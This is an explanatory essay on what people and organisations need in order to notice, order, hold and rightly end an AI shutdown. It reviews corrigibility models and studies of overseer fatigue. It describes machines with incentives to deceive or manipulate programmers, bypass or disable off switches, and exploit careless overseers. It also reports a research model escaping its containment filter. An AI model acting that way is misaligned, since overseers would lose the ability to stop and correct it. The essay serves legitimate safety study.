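# The human conditions for keeping AI systems overseen, stoppable and switched off

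## What a shutdown asks of people

A shutdown mechanism is a technical way to stop an artificial intelligence system, such as a command that ends a task, a control that cuts off users, or a procedure for taking a model out of service. Engineers build these mechanisms, legislators have begun to demand them, and researchers study how to make AI systems that do not resist them. However good the mechanism is, people still have to recognise that the system has become dangerous, order the shutdown, and keep the system off for as long as the danger lasts. The human conditions for a shutdown are what must be true of people and their organisations for them to do these things.

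In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with many steps on its own, to order medicines for its wards. One Tuesday night a pharmacist finds that the agent has been changing dose limits without permission. She calls the medical director, who orders it shut down, and the IT desk disables it within a minute. By Thursday the wards are running late because few nurses remember how to order by hand. The vendor thinks the fault was a one-off. Department heads complain to the chief operating officer, who has a quarterly target to meet. On Friday afternoon she turns the agent back on "for a limited trial", although nobody has found out why it changed the limits. Eleven days later it changes them again, and a patient receives a double dose.

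### Stops, overseers and decision-makers

A stop is any halt of an AI system's operation, from interrupting one task to withdrawing a model everywhere. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a single account, end all user access or shut a model down. It would also have regulators consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work to a backup system. The bill has sponsors from both parties (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

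A system can be stopped without being deleted. Under the same bill, a company that received a government order would have to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, along with the records of its operation. Investigators need the evidence, and a mistaken stop should be reversible. But a preserved system can also be back in use in an afternoon, as the hospital's was. The Center for Data Innovation, in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), pointed out that switch-off powers apply fully only to models that a vendor hosts and keeps closed. Nobody can withdraw the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

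Oversight is deliberate human monitoring of an AI system, with the ability to intervene, in order to reduce risk. This definition follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which stresses the word "deliberate": an organisation has to assign people to the work, train them and give them a place in its structure. An overseer is a person with that duty. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the overseer from the user, who only works with the system, and from superiors, who instruct the overseer. The distinction matters because the decision-maker, the person or body entitled to order a stop, is often one of those superiors. In the hospital group, the pharmacist did an overseer's work and the medical director was the decision-maker.

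Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to cooperate with human correction, including being shut down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The hospital's agent may have met that description on the Tuesday night, since it shut down when told to and did nothing to get itself switched on again.

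### Five tasks

People have to do five things in order: notice the danger, decide to stop the system, stop it, keep it stopped, and restart it only for good reasons.

Overseers are mainly responsible for noticing problems, though users also report them and automated monitors raise alerts. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant signs have to reach the overseer, who then has to pick them out and interpret them correctly. Who is best placed to notice depends on the danger. A radiologist can catch a wrong report on one patient, while a slow decline in accuracy may be visible only to a developer who looks at thousands of reports together.

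Who decides to stop an AI system depends on how much the stop would disrupt. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist overrides a single output, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends it. At an AI company, the first decision may belong to whoever is on call. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Executives and boards decide whether to withdraw a product or halt a large training run, and sometimes a government decides for them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign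 nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarised legal writer Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governed when, or by what standard, the government could do this.

Engineers and operations staff usually carry out a shutdown, and this can go wrong even at a company that has prepared for it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering that kept it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took roughly two and a half more hours to halt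 the run by hand. Nearly all of the delay came after a person knew of the alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but this doesn't include the time people spend noticing a problem and deciding to act.

Holding a stop means keeping the system off despite pressure to restart it. Executives and boards hold the stops they order themselves, and governments enforce theirs through inspection and penalties. Under the House bill, officials would verify that a company had obeyed an order, which would stay in force during any appeal. Users have to manage without the system and can press for its return. Politicians may press both for and against a slowdown. When OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, as Condon (2026)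 reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Meanwhile, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Restarting only on good grounds requires someone to define those grounds, preferably before the pressure builds. OpenAI said of the same pause that it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. TechSpot gave more detail, reporting that the company was to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, and that the model that had got out would not resume training at all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. The House bill details how to order and verify a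 stop but contains no test for ending one.

This list is longer than the usual account of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and go back to monitoring. This loop suits a radiologist who corrects reports all day, but it has no separate stage for the weeks when a system is off and the people around it want it back, which is when the hospital group failed.

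### Why all five matter

A failure at any of the five tasks undoes the rest, so the chances of success multiply. If each task succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each task would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Doing most tasks very well does not make up for doing one badly. If four tasks succeed 99% of the time but the restart decision is sound only half the time, the chain succeeds 48% of the time.

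The 90% is an assumption for illustration, and the calculation crudely treats each task as a single attempt. A pharmacist who misses the altered limits on Tuesday may catch them on Wednesday. A more serious problem is that the tasks are not independent. The same commercial pressure can leave overseers too little time to look, make a decision-maker reluctant to act, and cut the shutdown short. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets may reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, that the perceived downsides of intervening affect how people interpret warning signs, and that economic and reputational losses affect whether an intervention is feasible at all.

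A second calculation shows the effect of such a common cause. Suppose commercial pressure is strong in one incident out of four. Each task succeeds 98% of the time without it and 66% with it, so the average is still 90%. The chain now succeeds in about 90% of the calm incidents and 13% of the pressured ones, or 71% overall. That is better than 59%, but the failures are concentrated in the incidents where the system is most valuable to its owner. An organisation that rehearses its stops only on quiet days will never see these failures.

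Shared causes of error also make backups less reliable. If two overseers each miss 10% of dangers independently, they will both miss a danger 1% of the time. Under the mixed conditions just described, they will both miss it almost 3% of the time, because the pressure that distracts one also distracts the other. Adding overseers therefore helps less than it seems to if they all have the same manager and the same deadline.

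### What each person needs

The most useful account of what an individual overseer needs is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and proposes that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". A stop button may provide it. A broken stop button provides only what they call a pseudo-option, and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions as a matter of course.
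- Epistemic access: the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This includes what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: the person can decide for any course of action open to them and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Ditz and colleagues add threats from somebody else.
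- Fitting intentions: the person has "intentions that are fitting for their role", which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. A conflict of interest is enough to spoil this.

All four come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of each. Anyone setting up an arrangement can take the questions to ask from the definition, but has to decide case by case how much of each is enough.

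Like the tasks, the conditions are not independent of one another. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one affects. Exhaustion weakens epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Training is the only factor they mark as helping all four conditions. These markings are judgements based on the psychological literature, and the group did not measure the size of any effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though good design may not stop someone with bad intentions.

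Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, an overseer whose stop button does not work is neither effective nor responsible. Organisations may still blame that person, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or the organisation.

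The definition describes one person, but a shutdown usually involves several. In the hospital group, the pharmacist knew what had gone wrong but could not keep the agent off. The chief operating officer could have kept it off for a month, but she knew little about the fault and had a target that gave her a reason to turn it back on. Each of the four conditions was met by someone in the hospital group, but the person who made the decision on Friday did not meet all four. Anyone checking an oversight arrangement therefore has to check the four conditions separately for whoever performs each of the five tasks. For the task of holding a stop, they also have to check whether the conditions will still be met after some weeks of complaints.

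### The question of keeping a system off

In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, written after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Kim (2026) argued that AI safety has developed sophisticated models of shutdown and control but has no theory of the human conditions required to keep a system offline. Kim calls the missing capacity "reactivation resistance", meaning people's ability to keep a system off as institutional, social and psychological pressures to restart it mount.

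Kim was responding in part to a conference talk by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Conitzer's paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses giving an advanced AI system the primary goal of being turned off. According to Kim, the framework in the talk assumed that the operator was rational and that restarting the system required deliberate human judgement. Kim doubts both assumptions, because long use of an AI system may change the person using it.

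This complaint goes too far when applied to the whole field, because Sterz and colleagues had set out human conditions for oversight two years earlier, drawing on much older research into how people supervise machines. It is fair when applied to keeping a system switched off, since that research mostly doesn't cover what happens after someone intervenes. Kim's essay is an argument and does not test the capacity it describes. The surveys Kim cites concern emotional closeness to AI among American adults and Singaporean students, who are quite different groups from the people who would have to keep a frontier model switched off.

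Taken together, these writings suggest three kinds of human condition. Individual conditions are a person's attention, knowledge, skill and self-control, which most directly affect their ability to notice a danger and carry out a stop. Emotional conditions include fear of blame for a false alarm, an attachment that makes the system's absence painful, and worry that switching it off might wrong it. These can slow the decision to stop, and they have more time to affect people once the system is off. Organisational conditions can make up for some personal weaknesses, or put a conscientious person in an impossible position. They include authority, staffing, time, incentives and a fallback, which is a tested way of doing the work while the system is off. If the hospital's nurses had practised ordering by hand once a month, the chief operating officer would have had far fewer calls to answer on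 Friday.

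## What shutdown and corrigibility research assumes about people

Formal research on shutdown is mostly about machines. Researchers build a small mathematical model in which a machine chooses among a few actions, and they work out when it would let people switch it off. Each model must also represent the person at the switch, as anything from a probability that someone presses a button to a judge who is never wrong. How the model represents that person largely determines how far its results apply to an organisation with real staff.

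Each machine in these models has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. A machine has an "incentive" to do something when doing it raises that expected score, whether or not the machine has feelings.

### The human as a button press

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out the original form of the shutdown problem. It lists four requirements for a corrigible machine: it must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even in new systems that it builds. None of these requires the programmers to watch the machine or press the shutdown button in time.

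In their model, the machine acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. The machine scores outcomes by its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button and by a shutdown goal if somebody does. If scores under the shutdown goal are too low, the machine has an incentive to prevent the press, for example by deceiving the programmers. If they are too high, it has an incentive to get the button pressed, and might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

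Soares and colleagues then examined an adjustment called utility indifference, which makes the pressed and unpressed cases worth the same to the machine in expectation. This removes the simplest incentives to interfere with the button but leaves others. The machine will not give up even a trivial amount of its score to make sure that equipment it builds also obeys the button. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It values watching the toss at 5, but it values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the coin has landed heads in every case where the button stays unpressed. If people tended to press the button whenever the machine got news that was good by its own measure, it would have an incentive to change the people.

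This model represents the programmers only as a probability that they press the button, given each action the machine might take. It does not represent whether a press is correct or well timed. The negative results therefore hold however competent the programmers are. If a machine met every requirement, its safety would still depend on how well people decide when to press.

Thornley proved related results for a wider class of agents. A shutdown button is worth having because it would make an agent reliably stoppable if it always worked and people could press it whenever they wanted to. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice changes the probability of a press. The theorems suggest that agents patient and discriminating enough to be useful will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something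 up to do so. Thornley also assumes that all humans want the same things, acknowledges that this is false, and sets aside the questions that disagreement raises. Those questions matter in a real shutdown, as when the hospital group's medical director wanted the ordering agent off on Tuesday and the chief operating officer wanted it on by Friday.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) loosens this set-up. It replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and asks the machine to cooperate only in specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. People then have to specify those circumstances, which is harder than pressing a button. The paper also drops the rule that a machine must not cause its own shutdown, since a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

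### The human as a judge

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models the human as someone with preferences who can decide whether to switch a robot off. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer to the human by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what that is. She can tell whether the action would be good for her, although she could not write out all her preferences in advance. Her decision is therefore evidence about what is best for her, which gives the robot a reason to wait for it.

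Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.
- If the judge errs either way with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The incentive to defer is how much more deferring is worth than the best alternative. With a perfect judge, it is 4. It shrinks as she makes more mistakes and reaches zero at e = 0.4, where deferring and acting at once are both worth 2. The table below extends the calculation to other kinds of judge.

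| Human judge | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead if the machine defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 6 | +4 | 0% |
| Errs 20% of the time | 4 | +2 | 8% |
| Errs 40% of the time | 2 | 0 | 16% |
| Decides by coin toss | 1 | −1 | 20% |
| Approves everything | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | −2 | 0% |

If a judge approves everything, the machine loses nothing by asking her, so it can keep deferring. But she adds no protection, because harmful actions go ahead just as often as they would without her. An observer who saw only the machine's requests could not tell her from a good overseer. A judge who refuses everything would block every harmful action, but a machine that can bypass her gains 2 by doing so.

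The threshold is 0.4 because a machine that acts at once in this example is wrong 40% of the time, and when the possible gain and loss are the same size, deferring is better only if the human errs less often than that. If the machine is 95% confident that its action is good, with the same stakes, the human has to err less than 5% of the time. As machines become more confident, people must make fewer errors for this argument for deference to hold.

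Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general versions. If the human is rational, a robot never loses by deferring to her, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. If the robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is optimal only when she is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Making the robot less certain about what the human wants strengthens its incentive to defer, but too much uncertainty makes it useless.

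Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty could be enough to make a machine accept correction. They imagined a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist being turned off when the programmers want it to stop drugging people. It is uncertain only about what satisfies people, while the programmers' mistake was choosing satisfaction as the goal.

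### Judges who make mistakes

The same paper on the off-switch game models a "noisily rational" human, who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The chance that she allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. When the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is a gain minus a loss. The gain is σ² times the average rate at which her chance of approval rises with U. The loss is |μ| times the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. If she answers at random, the gain is zero but the loss remains.

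This model is optimistic about people in one respect, because the human makes far fewer mistakes when an action would do more harm. With β = 10, she wrongly allows an action that does 10 units of harm about 27% of the time, but the rate falls to about 0.7% for 50 units and about 0.005% for 100. Real overseers may find a large danger just as hard to recognise as a small one, especially if it is rare or looks like normal operation.

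Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed this restriction. They let the human have any error rate, and different rates for good and bad actions. The machine's best choice then depends on five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. (The printed theorem has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.)

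In the worked example, let f be the share of good actions that the human wrongly stops and m the share of bad ones that she wrongly allows. Deferring is worth 6 × (1 − f) − 4 × m, and acting without asking is worth 2. If she never stops a good action but misses 95% of the bad ones, deferring is worth 2.2, so the machine asks her every time. If she catches every bad action but stops 70% of the good ones, deferring is worth 1.8, so the machine bypasses her. The incentive to defer depends on how useful the human's answer is overall. An organisation worried about disasters cares far more about m, and would need to know it separately.

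Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as a rational one who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call such a model counterintuitive. In their own model, the human chooses partly at random when she is short of time or cannot tell two similar options apart. She sends the machine a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and the machine learns her tastes from them before deciding whether to defer. Using real machine learning models, they confirmed that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They assume that the amount of randomness in her choices is fixed and known to both sides, but few organisations know their overseers' error rates or whether those rates stay the same.

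Human error is also an argument for letting a machine disobey. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when a human is imperfectly rational, a machine that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. This is attractive if the machine has inferred her preferences correctly, but otherwise its disobedience removes the chance to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified a related weakness in their own model, which treats the human's decision as the only source of information about what she wants. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and only then decide.

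Recent models also allow for gaps in what the human sees. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of the game in which the human and the machine receive different observations. This is closer to ordinary work, where an overseer may approve a dangerous action, however good her judgement, because she hasn't seen the fact that makes it dangerous.

Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) assumes that paying attention to a machine is a burden on the human. At each step the machine chooses to act or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee. Human review happens only if the machine asks and the human has chosen to oversee. The human cannot override a machine that does not ask. Overman and Bayati adopt this restriction for settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or not feasible. They are concerned with what they call passive loss of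 control, in which people come to rely on a system too much or it makes too many decisions for them to follow. They prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' incentives, if the machine gains from more autonomy, the human is not harmed.

The overseer in this work still bears little resemblance to a tired employee. In one simulation, she chooses at random among moves that avoid immediate danger and learns from rewards when it is worth stepping in. In a more realistic test with software tools, a language model plays the human. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives her private information and makes oversight burdensome, but when she does oversee, she applies the best correction her beliefs allow. The models have begun to account for limits on how much oversight people can provide, but they mostly assume that people do it well once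 they start. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems may be working against their operators, also treats trusted human reviewers as a scarce resource.

### The human who never lapses

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the most explicit account of what a formal safety guarantee needs from people. Its running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends with it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window when she does. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

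- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the system continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. The system must behave so that this holds with probability one.
- Caution: the expected result of shutting the system down is no worse than a neutral baseline, which they set at zero.

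Together these guarantee that the system does the human no harm in expectation. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system does so. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has a value of zero or better if the caution condition holds.

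Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever her information calls for it. She need not know everything, and she may ask more often than necessary, so someone who always asks is perfectly vigilant but not very useful. If she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each necessary stop, independently each time, she has a 63% chance of missing at least one in a thousand. Carey and Everitt accept that requiring vigilance with probability one is strict, and they leave open how close to one is enough. They suggest AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, training systems to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying. All of these would give the human better information, but none would give her more time or protect her from a manager who wants the system running.

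Carey and Everitt's caution condition covers a case where human vigilance isn't enough. A system could make itself so useful that switching it off would do serious damage, and then even a vigilant human would have no reason to request a stop. They define caution as a condition on the system's behaviour, but whether it holds also depends on whether the organisation has a fallback, so it is partly a condition on people.

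"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" describes shutdown instructability as a joint property of the system and the human. The same model could have it with one operator and lack it with another, so a laboratory cannot certify the model for every operator. The paper names the need for constant supervision as the main drawback. It also examines an alternative, "shutdown alignment", which requires the system to stop whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This takes less supervision but also gives people less control, because it allows a system to manipulate them and ignore their instructions, provided it works out what they want and stops at the right moments.

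### Machines that switch themselves off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reduce the human's role in another way. They propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove once the system has done useful work. If the worry is hacking, for instance, developers could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. A system that cannot hack would do its tasks to get access to the safe, while one that learns to hack would open it and shut itself down. The shutdown acts as a tripwire, so nobody has to monitor for that capability directly.

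People still have work to do, but most of it comes earlier. They have to foresee which capabilities are dangerous and set each barrier to shutdown at the right height. If a barrier is too low, the system shuts down before it is useful, and if it is too high, the system can become dangerous before it can get past the barrier and shut down. People also have to keep their promise to let the system shut down once it has done its task.

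Soares and colleagues' result about rewarding shutdown too much applies here, since a system that gains from being shut down has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is "not so serious". They also respond to a related worry, that the system might try to disempower people before shutting down. They reply that the attempt could provoke people into blocking its goal, so trying to shut down directly is more reliable. They add that people who noticed an attempt to disempower them could let the system shut down at once. That reply depends on people noticing the attempt and being willing to give up a valuable system immediately.

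Conitzer works out a similar idea with two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that limit what a system can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying capability is enough to get out of it. Between the inner and the outer one is a simple shutdown button, which the system has the goal of using. An informal theorem then says that developers will never create a dangerous system, provided that four assumptions hold for every dangerous level of capability:

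- some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- developers will try a system between those two levels, and finish evaluating it before trying anything stronger;
- that system will immediately escape and press the button;
- "we will in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point".

The proof uses the assumptions in the order listed. Before a dangerous system exists, a weaker one escapes and shuts itself down, and the developers stop there. Only the third assumption is mainly about the machine. The first requires developers to have foreseen every dangerous capability, the second requires them to be patient, and the last requires them to show restraint.

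In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim wrote that the talk assumed a rational operator and a deliberate decision to restart. Conitzer's paper makes neither assumption. According to Conitzer, the usual approach, in which a system lets people shut it down when they want to, requires people to judge well and then act on their judgement, and "neither is a given", partly because they may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits. On restarting, Conitzer writes that going ahead might make sense after studying what happened, but that immediately making the next version harder to shut down would defeat the purpose. Conitzer also worries that people might become so dependent on a system that eventually shutting it down would seriously harm them.

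Kim and Conitzer therefore share more doubts than Kim's account suggests, although the talk may have differed from the paper. The paper's fourth assumption is in one way more demanding than the one Kim attributes to Conitzer, because it requires developers to stop building stronger systems altogether. It is also incomplete, since developers could meet it and still turn the same system back on. The theorem does not cover what would enable people to refrain from either. Whether developers halt is an empirical question, and Conitzer presents the assumption as a strong one that may well fail.

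### Off as the end of the story

Conitzer's discussion of restarting is unusual, because most of these models end at shutdown. In Thornley's basic setting, once someone presses the button, the agent shuts down and has no further choices. The off-switch game ends at shutdown with a payoff of 0. Overman and Bayati make "off" a state that the system can never leave. Carey and Everitt justify studying a single shutdown decision partly by arguing that a system is unlikely to resist further correction once it is off.

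After an AI system is switched off, the people who relied on it still have work to do, and that work piles up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that switching off one system may not stop a wider process, because other systems and people may already have acted on its outputs. It lists three assumptions behind the simple case for an off switch: people can identify the dangerous activity in time, locate it in components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. None of these assumptions covers what people do after the interruption.

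### Is it reasonable to idealise people?

The best defence of assuming an idealised human is that it isolates the machine's incentives. If a machine would interfere with its shutdown button even when a flawless person operates it, the person is not at fault and better staff training will not fix the problem. Soares and colleagues call their set-up a toy model and say they do not expect to fit real agents with literal shutdown buttons. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such work to textbook physics exercises about a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth slope without air resistance. Someone who cannot solve the simplified case will have more trouble with a real one.

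This defence works well for negative results but less well for positive ones. Soares and colleagues' finding that a badly set reward gives a machine reason to deceive its programmers does not depend on the programmers being competent. But the proof that a robot never loses by deferring to a human assumes that the human is rational, and Carey and Everitt's guarantee assumes that the human never lapses. Someone setting up oversight in practice can therefore accept the negative results more or less as they stand, but has to check whether the assumptions behind the positive ones hold for the people who will do the work.

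The physics comparison also misses that using an AI system may change the person who oversees it, whereas a sphere rolling down a slope does not make the slope steeper. Suppose an overseer starts by wrongly stopping 5% of good actions and wrongly allowing 5% of bad ones. In the worked example, deferring to her is worth 5.5, and harmful actions go ahead 2% of the time. After a year of mostly harmless requests, she wrongly stops only 1% of good actions but allows 60% of bad ones, so harmful actions go ahead 24% of the time. Deferring is still worth 3.54, well above the 2 from acting at once, so the machine keeps deferring and its behaviour gives no sign of trouble. These error rates are invented, but the research on overseers gives reason to expect some drift of this kind.

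Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient system which ensures vigilance leaves people in control even if their preferences and behaviour change, as long as the changes preserve vigilance. They mention that a person might come to pay less attention, but their theorem excludes that case. Researchers could model it by letting the human's error rate depend on how many requests she has approved, or on how long the system has been in use, and asking whether a machine would then have an incentive to wear her down. To do this well, they would need measurements of how overseers' error rates change.

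### What each work takes for granted

| Work | What people do in it | Human conditions it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Press the button or leave it alone | Someone presses when a stop is needed |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Allow a proposed action or switch the machine off | The human can tell good actions from bad; in the noisy version, she rarely errs when much is at stake |
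| Wängberg and colleagues | The same, with any error rates | The machine has fixed estimates of how often the human errs |
| Carey and Everitt | Request shutdown | She asks whenever her information calls for it, without a lapse; people can manage while the system is off |
| Thornley | Press a shutdown button | People control a working button, know when they want to press it, and all want the same thing |
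| Goldstein and Robinson | Build barriers to shutdown and remove them in return for work | Designers foresee dangerous capabilities, set the barriers correctly and let the system go |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Reveal preferences, then allow or stop an action | Her choices are noisy, but the amount of noise is fixed and known |
| Overman and Bayati | Trust the machine or pay the cost of overseeing it | She learns when oversight is worth its cost; nobody restarts the machine |
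| Conitzer | Build the sandboxes, test systems in order of strength and respond to a shutdown | Designers foresee every danger, finish each evaluation and stop building stronger AI after a shutdown |

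## Keeping overseers attentive

An overseer's error rate changes with how long she has been watching, how often something goes wrong and how many requests she has already approved. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades in people who supervise machines, and researchers have recently begun to measure them in people who supervise AI agents.

### How attention fails

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines as the watch gets longer and the signal gets rarer. This pattern is well documented, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses it as a hypothesis about language models. Automation bias can lead even alert people to accept a machine's wrong output. The bias is worse when they see the machine's answer before forming their own, because they then start their thinking from that answer.

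Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on and understanding what it means. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how people lose it when they move from doing a job to watching a machine do it, which leaves them poorly prepared to step in. Approval fatigue is a decline in scrutiny caused by having to approve too many actions, whereas vigilance declines when too little happens. An AI agent can cause both problems at once, since it may ask for approval hundreds of times but propose something dangerous only once or twice.

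### Experiments with AI agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier model that judges each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

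Anthropic was promoting the classifier that did so well, and the testers' own code was not at risk. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. But approval fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. A shutdown that relied on these testers to notice the danger would succeed at most 13.6% of the time. As in the off-switch game, a machine could still gain by asking overseers this careless, so its behaviour might not reveal the problem.

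Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. The company reads the 97% figure as a sign that many people click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't show it, because a perfect overseer would approve 99.8% of commands if two in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they think harder about plans, although they may reject some simply because they prefer another approach.

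Many people stop reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an alert user can't see from the command alone.

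In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed those checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

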